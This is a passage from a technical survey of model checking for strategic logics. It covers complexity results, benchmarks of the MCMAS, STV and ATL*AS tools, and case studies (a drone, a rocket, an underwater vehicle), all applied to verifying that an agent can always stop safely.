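1. Guess a uniform strategy for a.
2. Delete every transition that cannot occur if a follows it.
3. Use the ordinary CTL algorithm to check that every remaining run reaches an idle state.

Steps 2 and 3 are fast. The guess is difficult because a real program has to search for the strategy. Jamroga and Dix show that this search is hard by translating Boolean satisfiability into a game. In the game for the formula (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃), where ∨ means "or", an opponent picks one of the two bracketed clauses. The agent then picks a variable in that clause and declares it true or false. The agent reaches its goal if this makes the clause true.

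The agent can't distinguish between states that concern the same variable, so a uniform strategy must give that variable the same value in both clauses. The agent has a uniform strategy exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Here it can set x₁ and x₂ to true, so that x₁ satisfies the first clause and x₂ satisfies the second. The two-lock example corresponds to the contradictory formula x ∧ ¬x, because the agent would have to enter two different codes after the same observation.

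The agent's goal in this game has the same form as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle. So even with one strategic operator and only two agents who take turns, checking a requirement is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Jamroga and Dix had earlier claimed that the whole logic was NP-complete, but they made a mistake about negation. One good strategy proves that agent a can stop, but proving that it cannot stop requires ruling out every strategy. The NP result still holds for formulas without negation. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga's survey of the field, *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, also carries a notice that two of its theorems are incorrect, so an engineer who relies on a complexity result should check it in the paper that proves it.

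### Why perfect recall can make the problem undecidable

Dima and Tiplea's undecidability proof for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall uses *Turing machines*, simple computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. They turn any Turing machine into a finite model with three agents, in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts on an empty tape.

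No single state of a finite model can hold an unlimited tape, so the proof spreads the tape over many possible runs, which branch according to agent 3's choices. At a given moment, one run represents the first cell, another the second, and so on, with further runs for the separators between cells. Agents 1 and 2 remember what they observed at the branches. Each can tell distant parts of the tape apart but cannot distinguish certain neighbouring parts.

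Suppose the machine's head, which marks the cell it is reading, moves one cell to the right. The agents pass this information along as follows:

1. In the run for the current cell, agent 1 has to announce the machine's next transition. Any other move leads to an error state where ok is false.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this run from the one for the separator on the right, so it makes the same announcement there.
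3. In the separator's run, agent 2 then has to repeat the announcement to avoid the error state.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the separator's run from the one for the next cell, so it repeats the announcement there too. This moves the head to that cell.

For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine never halts, agents 1 and 2 can avoid the error state forever by announcing each transition correctly. If it halts, they run out of correct announcements and cannot avoid the error state. An algorithm that could always check ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

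The proof uses G ("always"), whereas a stopping requirement uses F ("eventually"). Alur and colleagues had already reported in 2002 that the version of the problem with F is undecidable, relying on an unpublished proof by Mihalis Yannakakis.

The proof requires two cooperating agents whose views differ. A single agent can reduce everything it remembers to the set of states it currently considers possible, and a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. With two agents, each may also have to consider what the other considers possible, what the other thinks it considers possible, and so on without limit.

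The problem becomes decidable again if the agents' views form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything the next one sees. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove this for ATL\* in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*. If an agent and its operator have to cooperate to stop the agent, the designers could meet this condition by showing the operator everything the agent observes.

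Another approach is to limit memory. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) proves that checking ATL stays Δ₂ᴾ-complete if each strategy has a fixed amount of memory. In the version of the two-lock example where a sees b take the lock, a needs to remember only one of two facts, so a check with two memory states finds the strategy. If the memory must be finite but has no fixed limit, the problem is undecidable again.

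An engineer can also settle many cases with two decidable checks. The first is the earlier check for an all-seeing agent. If that agent has no strategy that works, neither does an agent with partial information. The second check looks for a uniform memoryless strategy that works, which an agent with perfect recall could also use. Only cases that pass the first check and fail the second remain open.

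### Why "linear time" is misleading

The m in the bound m × ℓ can be very large. Suppose a system has 20 agents, each with five local states. If every combination can occur, there are 5²⁰ global states, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. If each agent always has two moves, each global state has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of moves. Multiplying the two gives m = 10²⁰ combinations of state and moves. A program that examined a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years for a single search, and each additional agent of the same kind would multiply the time by ten.

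Researchers call the growth in the number of states *state explosion*. Here it comes from combining the agents' local states, but adding variables has the same effect, since a program with n yes-or-no variables may have 2ⁿ states. Sixty such variables can record the states of all 20 agents, so a description a few pages long can produce a model too large to store.

Engineers therefore write compact descriptions. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, study models that list the states but describe the transitions by conditions. The program goes through the conditions in order and uses the first that is true. State W of the running example needs only three:

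- If a continues, go to W.
- If b and c both send requests, go to L.
- Otherwise, go to I.

An explicit model needs eight entries for the same state. If 19 other programs had to send requests together to cause the fault, the compact model would still need three conditions, while the explicit model would need 1,048,576 entries.

The saving makes step 2 of the algorithm harder. To decide whether a state belongs in the set, the program must check whether the coalition has a joint move that works against every response, and there may be exponentially many joint moves and responses. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that model checking ATL on such models is Δ₃ᴾ-complete. This class resembles Δ₂ᴾ, but the instant solver can also determine whether some choice works against every response. Jamroga and Dix, in *Model Checking Abilities of Agents*, obtain the same class when they measure a model by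 its states and agents instead of its transitions.

The input languages of real model checkers also avoid listing the states. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) studies a simplified version of the language used by the model checker Mocha. Each agent is a module that controls some yes-or-no variables and has a list of commands, each consisting of a condition and an update. If the conditions of several commands are true, the agent can choose among them.

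Checking ATL on models in this language is EXPTIME-complete, so every method takes exponential time on some inputs. One method is to write out the full model and run the linear-time algorithm on it. Checking coalition logic, which looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, is PSPACE-complete. Van der Hoek and colleagues also cite an earlier result that checking CTL is PSPACE-complete for compact descriptions of concurrent programs. Cooperative possibility is a CTL property, so it may be easier to check than the idle guarantee on a compact description, although both take linear time on an explicit model.

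*Symbolic* model checkers represent a set of states as a logical expression to avoid listing the states individually. For example, the expression "the lock is free" may describe billions of states. To carry out step 2 symbolically, a program can follow a procedure like the one in *ATL\*AS*. It forms an expression for all transitions that leave the current set, uses it to find the moves of agent *a* that some response can spoil, and discards those moves. The result is the set of states where agent *a* still has a move. The expressions may stay short or grow exponentially, depending on the model.

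Jamroga's *Easy Yet Hard* warns that complexity results for the same problem can differ depending on how researchers set it up, and that they often don't reflect how hard the problem is in practice. A claim that ATL can be checked in linear time is of little use to an engineer unless it specifies how the model is written.

### What the idle guarantee costs

The idle guarantee is a short ATL formula, so checking it avoids the heavy computation that ATL\* and strategy logic require for long formulas. State explosion is still a problem, because both searches may have to cover the whole model.

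Checking the idle guarantee avoids some of the extra computation that compactly described transitions require, because a is the only agent inside the second pair of brackets. The high complexity in Laroussinie and colleagues' result comes partly from the number of joint moves available to a coalition. A single agent usually has few moves, so a program can try each one, using a satisfiability solver to check whether the other agents have any response that leads outside the set. If they have none for some move, the program adds the state to the set. Checking the guarantee on these models is therefore in Δ₂ᴾ, below the Δ₃ᴾ of ATL in general.

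If a sees only part of the state and uses memoryless strategies, checking the idle guarantee is in NP, by Jamroga and Dix's result for formulas without negation. Finding the strategies may take exponential time, but checking them once found takes only polynomial time. An engineer whose agent already has a fixed stopping routine can skip the search, delete the transitions that the routine never uses and run the CTL check on the rest.

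If a also has perfect recall, the undecidability proof does not apply to the guarantee, because the proof needs at least two agents acting together. Alur and colleagues prove that checking ATL with imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete when every coalition has a single member, for models in which the agents take turns and a can observe whether it has reached its goal. The outer ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G adds only an ordinary search over the states. If a can stop only with the help of an operator h, the inner part becomes ⟨⟨a, h⟩⟩F idle, and the problem may again be undecidable unless one of them sees everything the other sees or their memory has a fixed limit.

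## Measured performance of the model checkers

Tool developers measure a model checker's performance by running it on a series of models that grow in regular steps, for instance by one train or one voter at a time, until it runs out of time or memory. They do this because worst-case bounds don't show whether a particular model will take a minute or a week to check. This section covers four tools.

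| Tool | Formulas | What the coalition sees and remembers | How it stores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | CTL, ATL and knowledge operators | mainly an all-seeing coalition | as sets of states |
| STV | one strategic operator, then a temporal goal | its own local states, with no memory | state by state |
| VITAMIN | 12 logics by October 2025 | depends on the module | depends on the module |
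| ATL\*AS | ATL\* | everything, with perfect recall | as sets of states |

### MCMAS: storing sets of states as diagrams

MCMAS is an open-source symbolic model checker. An engineer describes each agent by its variables, the moves it may make under each condition, and how its variables change. The tool stores sets of states as *binary decision diagrams*, which are graphs that branch on yes-or-no variables in a fixed order, with identical parts merged.

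The size of a binary decision diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. Suppose several programs each have a request flag and a reply flag, and the diagram represents the set of states where every reply matches its request. If the diagram tests each reply flag straight after its request flag, its size grows in proportion to the number of programs. If it tests all the request flags first, it has to keep track of all their values, and its size roughly doubles with each extra program.

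MCMAS's developers saw a large effect of this kind when they tested the March 2015 release on a puzzle about a general, Tian Ji, who races his horses against a king's. With 40 horses, the check took under four minutes with one variable order and more than 24 hours with another. The order that was fastest with 40 horses took 41 minutes with 35, so a model's size is a poor guide to how long the check will take. The developers also analysed models of business services with up to 10¹² states.

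The puzzle's formula, ⟨⟨Tian Ji⟩⟩F win, has the same form as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle. But the king in this model always runs his horses in the same order, so the test doesn't measure how the tool performs under interference.

*Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, an undated paper by Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, reports how long it takes to search for coalitions. They ran MCMAS once for each possible coalition in a model of trains that need a controller's permission to pass a gate. With ten trains and the controller, checking all 2,048 coalitions took 382 seconds, or about 0.19 seconds each. Limiting the search to coalitions of at most two agents cut the time to 12 seconds.

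The same loop could search for blocking coalitions by checking ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G ¬idle for each coalition C. With 19 other agents, as in the earlier case, checking every coalition would take more than a day even if each check took no longer than it did with ten trains.

### ATL\*AS: longer goals and runs that end

Before 2025, an engineer could check an ATL\* requirement by translating it into the one-goal fragment of strategy logic and using MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their tool with this extension in October 2025. In their benchmark, several processes compete for a resource, and each must have a strategy that ensures that whenever it is waiting, it eventually stops waiting. Replacing "waiting" with "has an unanswered stop command" turns this into a stopping requirement.

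| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s (about 17 hours) |

With six processes, ATL\*AS was about 2,800 times faster than its competitor. It uses newer methods for building automata and solving games, but it also handles a simpler logic. The largest model in the comparison had only 257 states.

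ATL\*AS can handle much larger models if every run ends after a fixed number of steps. It checked the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F counter_max on a counter model with over three million states in under an hour and a half, using a computer with 16 GB of memory. A version that lists states individually needed more than 27 hours for just under 500,000 states. Formula length was more limiting than model size. On a model with only about 1,000 states, the tool could check a goal of reaching 18 counter values in sequence, but with 19 values, every program it used to translate the goal into an automaton ran out of resources.

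On finite runs, the idle guarantee can fail even for an agent with a reliable stop command. If runs end after 100 steps, a positive result for ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle means that a can stop before the end. But the guarantee also applies to the last state of each run, where a has no time left and must already be idle. A working agent that needs three steps to stop would therefore fail. An engineer can avoid this by using infinite runs or by requiring the ability to stop only in states that leave enough time.

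Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers with two automated defenders. The tool checked versions of this model with over a million states in under an hour. It also found the smallest budget with which the defenders could ensure that a server was not compromised at the end of ten steps. This budget ranged from 10 to 14, depending on how the defenders judged suspicious activity.

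Real defenders would see only part of what the attacker does, while ATL\*AS assumes that agents see everything. The model compensates by making some defensive moves available only when a defender's suspicion is high enough. However, a strategy can choose among the available moves using facts the defender cannot see.

### STV: making the model smaller

STV searches for uniform memoryless strategies and keeps every state of the model in memory. *STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) added two ways to work with a smaller model.

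*Partial-order reduction* removes redundant orderings of independent steps. Suppose ten programs each write one entry in their own log, in any order. The model needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which programs have written so far. If the order makes no difference to the coalition or to the facts in the formula, the tool can automatically keep a single order, which passes through only 11 states.

The other method is *bisimulation checking*. The engineer designs a smaller model by hand and lists which of its states correspond to which states of the original. The tool then checks in polynomial time whether the correspondence preserves what the coalition can achieve. Finding a suitable smaller model automatically is at least as hard as checking the original.

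Kurpiewski and colleagues gave no running times for either method in 2021. They wrote that, in case studies of voting systems, state explosion still prevented verification of "anything but toy models".

A year later, Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga (2022), in *STV+AGR*, added *assume-guarantee* checking, which examines one component at a time. For an agent a, it works as follows:

1. Combine the components that interact closely with a.
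2. Remove the details that a does not interact with. The result, called the *assumption*, can do everything the original components can do, and possibly more.
3. Check whether a has a strategy that works against the assumption.

If agent a has such a strategy, the strategy also works in the full system, because the other components can do no more than the assumption allows. If a has none, the reason may be behavior that the assumption allows but the real components cannot produce.

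The method was tested on a model in which a coercer may punish voters. The times in the table are for the approximate check described below.

| Voters | States in the full model | Time | States with the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 s | 161 | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,167 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | about 279,000 | out of memory | 7,889 | 0.8 s |
| 5 | not built | out of memory | about 55,200 | 11 s |

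Each extra voter multiplies the number of states by 23 in the full model and by 7 in the smaller one. The method therefore delays state explosion but does not prevent it. At the same rate, the smaller model would still have about 930 million states with ten voters.

The formula in this test required a condition to always hold, whereas stopping only has to happen eventually. Assumptions can cause more trouble when the goal is for something to happen eventually. Suppose another program, b, always releases a lock after two steps, and agent a can then stop. If the assumption about b leaves out its step counter, it allows b to hold the lock forever, and the check fails even though the real agent can always stop. The engineer would have to restore the counter and run the check again.

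The test also involved a coalition of only one voter. For a larger coalition, the engineer has to split the goal into a local goal for each member. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) proposes two schemes for this when agents have imperfect information. Earlier rules for ATL covered only agents with perfect information.

### Lower and upper approximations

An engineer can avoid an exact search for uniform strategies by running two easier checks. The requirement is false if its *upper approximation* is false, and true if its *lower approximation* is true. If the upper approximation is true and the lower one is false, the result is inconclusive. The earlier check for an all-seeing agent is an upper approximation.

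A useful lower approximation is harder to find. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) reports experiments with a simple version of the backward search, which looks for a uniform move one step at a time. It was dramatically faster than exact checking, but its results showed no correlation with the correct ones. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, then proved that this simple search gives neither a lower nor an upper approximation, and developed one that does give a lower approximation. For a single agent a, it works as follows:

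1. Start with the states in which a knows that it is idle.
2. Take a group of states that look the same to a. Add the whole group if a has one move which, repeated as often as necessary, leads from every state in the group into the current set without passing through any other group.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

Each group keeps the move that qualified it, so the moves together form a uniform strategy. This is why a positive result is reliable.

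The search succeeds in the earlier example of two identical-looking states with a stop button because it lets the agent repeat a move as often as needed. In the two-lock example, it correctly rejects L1 and L2. The upper approximation is true there, so the combined result is "unknown".

The result can also be "unknown" when the agent is in fact able to stop. Suppose A1 and A2 look the same to the agent, and so do B1 and B2. Its only move is to press a stop button:

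| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| A1 | B1 |
| A2 | idle |
| B1 | idle |
| B2 | A2 |

The agent always becomes idle within two steps, but the search adds neither the A group nor the B group. It cannot add the A group first because A1 leads to B1, and it cannot add the B group first because B2 leads to A2.

For a single agent, both approximations take linear time on an explicit model. For a larger coalition, the lower approximation no longer takes linear time because it must account for what the members know about one another.

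Jamroga and colleagues compared the approximations with exact checking on an earlier version of the voting model. They first checked whether the coercer can make sure a voter either votes as instructed or is punished, which is true in this model. Exact checking took about 15 seconds with two voters and timed out with three. With four voters and 50,625 states, both approximations gave the correct result in about 38 seconds, including model building. But exact checking was faster for a second property, which was false. It took 0.12 seconds with four voters, while building the model for the approximations took 14 seconds.

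They also found that their approximations were of no use for two standard benchmarks of the time, the horse race and a game about castles. In both models, players forget moves they have just made, so even one step before winning they consider possible some states that their own strategy could not have reached. The engineer can avoid this by adding memory of those moves to the model, as with the lock that an agent sees another program take.

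Later experiments in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) used the same approach, and the two approximations always agreed. Other models may still produce "unknown".

### What a result means for the idle guarantee

In ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, only the subformula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle depends on what agent a can see. An engineer can therefore approximate the set of states where it is true, then use ordinary exact search to check whether the system always stays in that set.

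| Result of the check | Idle guarantee in the model |
|---|---|
| lower approximation is true | true |
| upper approximation is false | false, whatever a can see or remember |
| lower is false and upper is true | unknown |
| a can stop from every reachable state against an assumption that covers all the other components' behaviour | true |
| a cannot always stop against that assumption | unknown |

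A result of "true" can be trusted if it comes from a lower approximation, but from an upper approximation it shows only that an agent that could see the system's full state could stop. An engineer whose tool reports only "true" needs to find out which kind of check it ran.

### How well the benchmarks represent real agents

Most of these benchmarks are puzzles or simple models that developers can enlarge. They show how running time grows with model size, but real software is less regular, so diagrams and reductions may work less well on it. The server attack is closer to a real design, since Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli based it on a simulator of network attacks. None of the benchmarks models an AI agent with a shutdown routine.

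The figures also can't be used to rank the tools. MCMAS's 10¹² states in 2015, the 55,200 states of STV's reduced model in 2022 and ATL\*AS's three million in 2025 were obtained on different computers, with different formulas and different assumptions about what agents see. Of the results here, only the comparison between ATL\*AS and MCMAS-SL[1G] comes from running two tools on the same problem.

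In *VITAMIN*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) chose not to benchmark their tool against other model checkers. They designed VITAMIN because they found MCMAS and STV hard to extend and hard for non-experts to use. Its logics, models and checking methods are separate modules, and a web page can guide users through building a model. They argued that benchmarks would mean little because VITAMIN could incorporate any other tool's method, and the comparison would then be between VITAMIN and itself. But an engineer still needs to know how large a model the existing modules can handle.

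VITAMIN may still be the only option for requirements written in obstruction ATL, the logic in which a demon with a limited budget disables moves. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) reported that it was the only known tool that supported this logic.

Jamroga and colleagues noted in 2016 that most published experiments used very simple formulas, with no strategic operator nested inside another. The MCMAS, STV and ATL\*AS tests described here also used such formulas, so none of them tested the nested form of the idle guarantee. The timed experiments by Jensen, Larsen and colleagues did include nested coalitions.

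This gap matters little for an agent that observes the full state, because nesting only adds another search. It matters more for STV, whose assume-guarantee version accepts only formulas with a single strategic operator. An engineer can work around this limit by adding a new initial state, from which an outside player can send the system to any reachable state of the original model, and checking ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle at that new state. Jamroga and colleagues use a similar construction to convert between the objective and subjective readings of a formula.

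If the agent sees the whole state, this check passes exactly when the idle guarantee holds. If it sees only part of the state and has no memory, a positive result still proves the guarantee, because one uniform strategy works from every reachable state. A negative result is inconclusive in this case, because the agent may still be able to stop from every reachable state by using different strategies for different starting states.

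## Case studies of multi-agent systems checked for safe stopping or recovery

Researchers have also run model checkers on designs for real or realistic machines, and three of these studies check something close to safe stopping. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a drone can reach a rescue zone while another drone pursues it. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies a rocket that can shut off its own engine. *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues) checks that a research submarine ends its mission when its battery runs low.

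| | Drone | Rocket | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | a carrier and a "villain" | the rocket | 27, including subsystems, the environment and a human observer |
| Safe state | in the rescue zone | on course, or engine disengaged | mission terminated |
| Adversary | the villain, with one fixed strategy | none, since weather is a matter of chance | 13 injected faults |
| Logic | ATL with limits on strategies | ATL and probabilistic ATL | CTL with knowledge operators |
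| Verdict | true | true without probabilities, mixed with them | true |

None of the three studies checked the idle guarantee.

### A drone with a limited battery

In the drone study, the carrier has to take an object to the rescue zone across a grid with four positions on each axis. It cannot recharge its battery. Moving up costs 2 units of energy, moving right costs 3 and idling costs 1, and the carrier has 5 units. The formula is

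⟨⟨carrier⟩⟩≤2,≤5 (¬(dist < 0.5) U safe).

It means that the carrier can reach the zone, and keep the villain at least 0.5 away until then, with a strategy of complexity at most 2 that uses at most 5 units. The strategy must be a natural strategy, the kind of ordered rule list described earlier. Complexity is defined as the number of symbols in the rules' conditions, but the case study treats it as the number of rules. Facts in this logic can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, but the tool counts a formula as true only if its degree is 1.

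The tool returned a strategy with two rules for the carrier:

1. If the villain is at least 0.5 away, move right.
2. Otherwise, move up.

Moving right once and up once uses all 5 units.

The evidence for this verdict is weaker than the formula requires. ATL's operator covers everything the villain might do, but the tool also returned a strategy for the villain, in which it moves down whenever the carrier is at least 0.5 away. The final model contains only moves that fit both strategies, so it does not cover a villain that moves sideways.

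The printed rules also seem to conflict with the formula. The carrier moves up only when the villain is closer than 0.5, but the formula forbids the villain from being that close until the carrier is in the zone. If the carrier must move both up and right to get there, it breaks the requirement on the way. The accompanying text swaps the conditions, but then the carrier moves right only after the villain has come too close. This may be a misprint, and an engineer should rerun the published code before relying on the result.

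The study contains no property about aborting, withdrawing or landing. Idling is one of the drone's actions, but a drone with 5 units can idle for at most five steps. An abort requirement would need a landed state in which the drone uses no energy:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨carrier⟩⟩≤k,≤b F landed

Adding such a state would not be enough, because the energy limit belongs to the strategic operator and the states do not record the remaining charge. When the program evaluated the inner operator, it would treat a carrier that had used 4 of its 5 units as having all 5 again. The engineer would have to add the remaining charge to each state, which could make the model six times as large.

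### What it costs to check simple strategies

Aruta and colleagues try candidate strategies one at a time and check each with the method described earlier for uniform strategies. The amount of computation required depends on the complexity limit k and the energy limit b.

| What the program checks | Cost |
|---|---|
| memoryless strategies, with k and b fixed | polynomial time |
| memoryless strategies, one strategic operator and a true-or-false goal, with k and b varying | NP-complete |
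| memoryless strategies, any formula, with k and b varying | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| strategies with memory | polynomial memory is enough |

The polynomial bound can still be very large. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of candidates by roughly n^(k²) × m^k, where n is the number of symbols available for conditions and m is the number of moves. With ten symbols and four moves, this is 160,000 candidates if k is 2, but about 10²⁸ if k is 5.

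For strategies with memory, the program follows every run to a depth at which some configuration must have repeated. The procedure as printed would wrongly accept a strategy that never stops. It returns "false" only if the condition before "until" fails, and it drops any run that reaches the depth limit. F idle means "true U idle", so its condition never fails. The procedure should return "false" whenever a run reaches the limit without reaching the goal. The error may exist only in the printed version, since the tool's results matched those of an established checker in nearly 1,000 tests.

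In their experiments, Aruta and colleagues followed runs with memory for only five steps because deeper searches were slow. Five steps are enough for a drone that has 5 units of energy and uses at least 1 unit per action, but not for a shutdown routine that takes more than five steps.

### A rocket that can disengage its engine

The Perun rocket, built by the Polish company SpaceForest, is 11.5 metres tall and carries experiments to an altitude of up to 150 km. At each step in the model, the rocket can continue or disengage its engine. Each state records the time and the rocket's velocity, position and orientation. A state is "good" if the rocket is close enough to its planned trajectory, for example within about 500 metres. The probabilities of moving between states come from counting what happened next in test flights and simulations.

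Kurpiewski and colleagues checked three requirements:

- **Finish on course:** ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩F(good ∧ finish)
- **Disengaged only on course:** ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩G(disengaged → good)
- **Finish on course or disengaged:** ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩G(finish → (good ∨ disengaged))

They also checked versions in which the rocket must be able to achieve each goal with probability at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9. In one set of models the rocket can observe its exact state, and in another only rounded sensor readings. The table gives the highest of the three thresholds the rocket met, for models with different time steps.

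| Requirement | What the rocket sees | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finish on course | exact state | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | timed out |
| finish on course | rounded readings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | timed out |
| disengaged only on course | exact state | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| disengaged only on course | rounded readings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| finish on course or disengaged | exact state | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
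| finish on course or disengaged | rounded readings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The time step can change the verdict. With exact readings, "disengaged only on course" passes at 0.5 with steps of 1 and 0.2 seconds but fails with steps of 0.5 and 0.1 seconds.

Without probabilities, all three requirements were true at every step size, which is hard to reconcile with the failures in the table. Adding probabilities to a model's existing transitions doesn't break a strategy that works on every run, so the requirements should also pass at every threshold. One possible explanation is that the rocket in the model without probabilities also chooses the weather. In the study's agent framework, each event leads to exactly one next state, so different outcomes require different events, and the model describes no agent besides the rocket that could choose them. The result would then show only that the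 rocket can meet the requirements if the weather is favorable.

Two of the requirements also have trivial solutions. A rocket that never disengages satisfies "disengaged only on course", and one that disengages at launch satisfies "finish on course or disengaged", even if it can't see anything. Both requirements should therefore pass at 0.9, but "disengaged only on course" never did, and the other failed with rounded readings. The model must restrict the rocket's choices in some way, or the engine must sometimes disengage for other reasons. The data may be responsible, because counting gives no probability for a move that the rocket never made in a given state.

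The study does have a property about shutting off the engine, but none about aborting to a safe landing. A rocket without thrust is still moving, and "good" describes its distance from the planned path at that moment rather than where it will come down. A requirement for a safe abort might be

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(bad → ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩P≥0.999 F(disengaged ∧ landed clear)),

where "landed clear" means that the rocket came down outside every restricted area. The threshold is higher because a probability of 0.9 would allow one abort in ten to fail. To cover interference with the disengage command, the engineer would also have to add an opponent, such as a radio jammer.

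### An underwater vehicle with injected faults

The submarine, Autosub6000, surveys the deep seafloor and has travelled under Arctic sea ice, where nobody could have rescued it. Ezekiel and colleagues translated its 15,000-line engineering model into the input language of MCMAS. They then added faults automatically, using a method for multi-agent systems that Ezekiel and Lomuscio had developed in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*. A separate agent controls each fault and may trigger it constantly, at random or only during part of the run.

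The engineers helped choose 13 faults and write 85 specifications. MCMAS checked all 85 in just under two hours on a model with about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states. In simplified notation, the one about low power is

AG((¬appears faulty ∧ low power) → AF terminated).

The property requires that once the vehicle's battery has run low, every run reaches a state in which the control software has terminated the mission. It does not cover runs in which a human observer may see that the vehicle is faulty. MCMAS evaluated the property as true.

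If we replace AF with ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F, the formula remains true but becomes weaker, because it then means only that the controller can end the mission, not that it will. For a finished program, the CTL version is more informative. But both versions apply only after the battery has run low, whereas the idle guarantee requires that the controller can end the mission from every reachable state. If the controller's program ends a mission only in response to certain faults, the guarantee could fail on a trouble-free dive.

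ATL would have been more useful if the check had failed, because the engineers could then have used it to search for the faults responsible. For each set C of fault agents, they could have checked whether C can prevent termination forever, written ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G ¬terminated. Thirteen faults form 8,192 sets. At the study's average of about 85 seconds per specification, checking them all would take eight days, but checking only single faults and pairs would take about two hours.

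Ezekiel and colleagues also checked what the controller knows when it terminates a mission. It knows that either the power is low or one of four obstacle-avoidance problems has occurred, but it does not know which, so the vehicle can stop correctly without being able to report the exact cause.

"Terminated" is a state of the control software, so the formula does not establish that the vehicle then reaches the surface or that its crew can find it. The model also replaces the vehicle's continuous motion with a finite set of states.

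### Who has to help with recovery

A system can also be acceptable if it sometimes enters an unsafe state but can always return to a safe one. Because proving that software never breaks its rules takes a lot of effort, Carnegie Mellon University's SoDA project explores whether recoverability is easier to guarantee. The project acknowledges that a system that always recovers may be less safe than one that never fails. It also allows for systems that can recover from some violations of a rule but not from others.

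Because the project uses CTL, it checks only that the agents could cooperate to restore safety after any violation, written AG(violated → EF safe). Suppose agent a must keep a shared disk from filling up. If a's own files fill the disk, a can delete them. If another program's log fills it, only that program can make space. EF safe is true in both cases, but ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F safe is true only in the first.

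An engineer can check several formulas at each violation to find out how much help the agent needs. Here h is a human operator, and all agents see the full state.

| Strongest formula that is true | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| AF safe | nothing, since every run recovers |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F safe | the right moves by a |
| ⟨⟨a, h⟩⟩F safe | the right moves by a and h |
| EF safe | cooperation from other agents as well |
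| none of these | recovery is impossible |

Each formula in the table implies those below it. Control engineers often describe the same problem as a game between a controller and its environment. Alur and colleagues point out that ATL model checking can express this controllability question, so we can restate the engineers' result as ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F safe without changing its meaning.

### Whether recovery comes in time

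Many physical systems have a backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects danger. For these systems, *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) defines recovery as a return to a lower-risk situation within t clock ticks. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, checking a single recovery period is enough to prove recoverability for runs of any length.

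One condition is that the system must not pass all the way through the alarm range between two measurements. Suppose a vehicle raises an alarm when an obstacle is between 10 and 15 metres away, and measures the distance once a second. At 8 metres per second, it can go from 16 metres to 8 without recording a distance in the alarm range. A proof that recovery always follows an alarm would not cover this case.

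*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) uses equations for continuous motion instead of a finite model. It proves that if a fallback controller takes over from the last state that passed the monitor, the system remains within its proven safe limits during the motion that follows. This guarantee resembles the strategic formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G safe. A vehicle could satisfy that formula by driving safely forever, so the guarantee does not show that the vehicle can stop.

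Recovery can also cause damage. *RISK* (2026) describes a procedure that labels each recorded run of an industrial control system "recoverable", "infeasible" or "unsafe". Suppose a tank starts to overfill, and the backup controller opens a drain that needs 60 seconds to bring the level down. Recovery is infeasible if the tank overflows after 40 seconds, and unsafe if the drained liquid floods a second tank before the level is back to normal.

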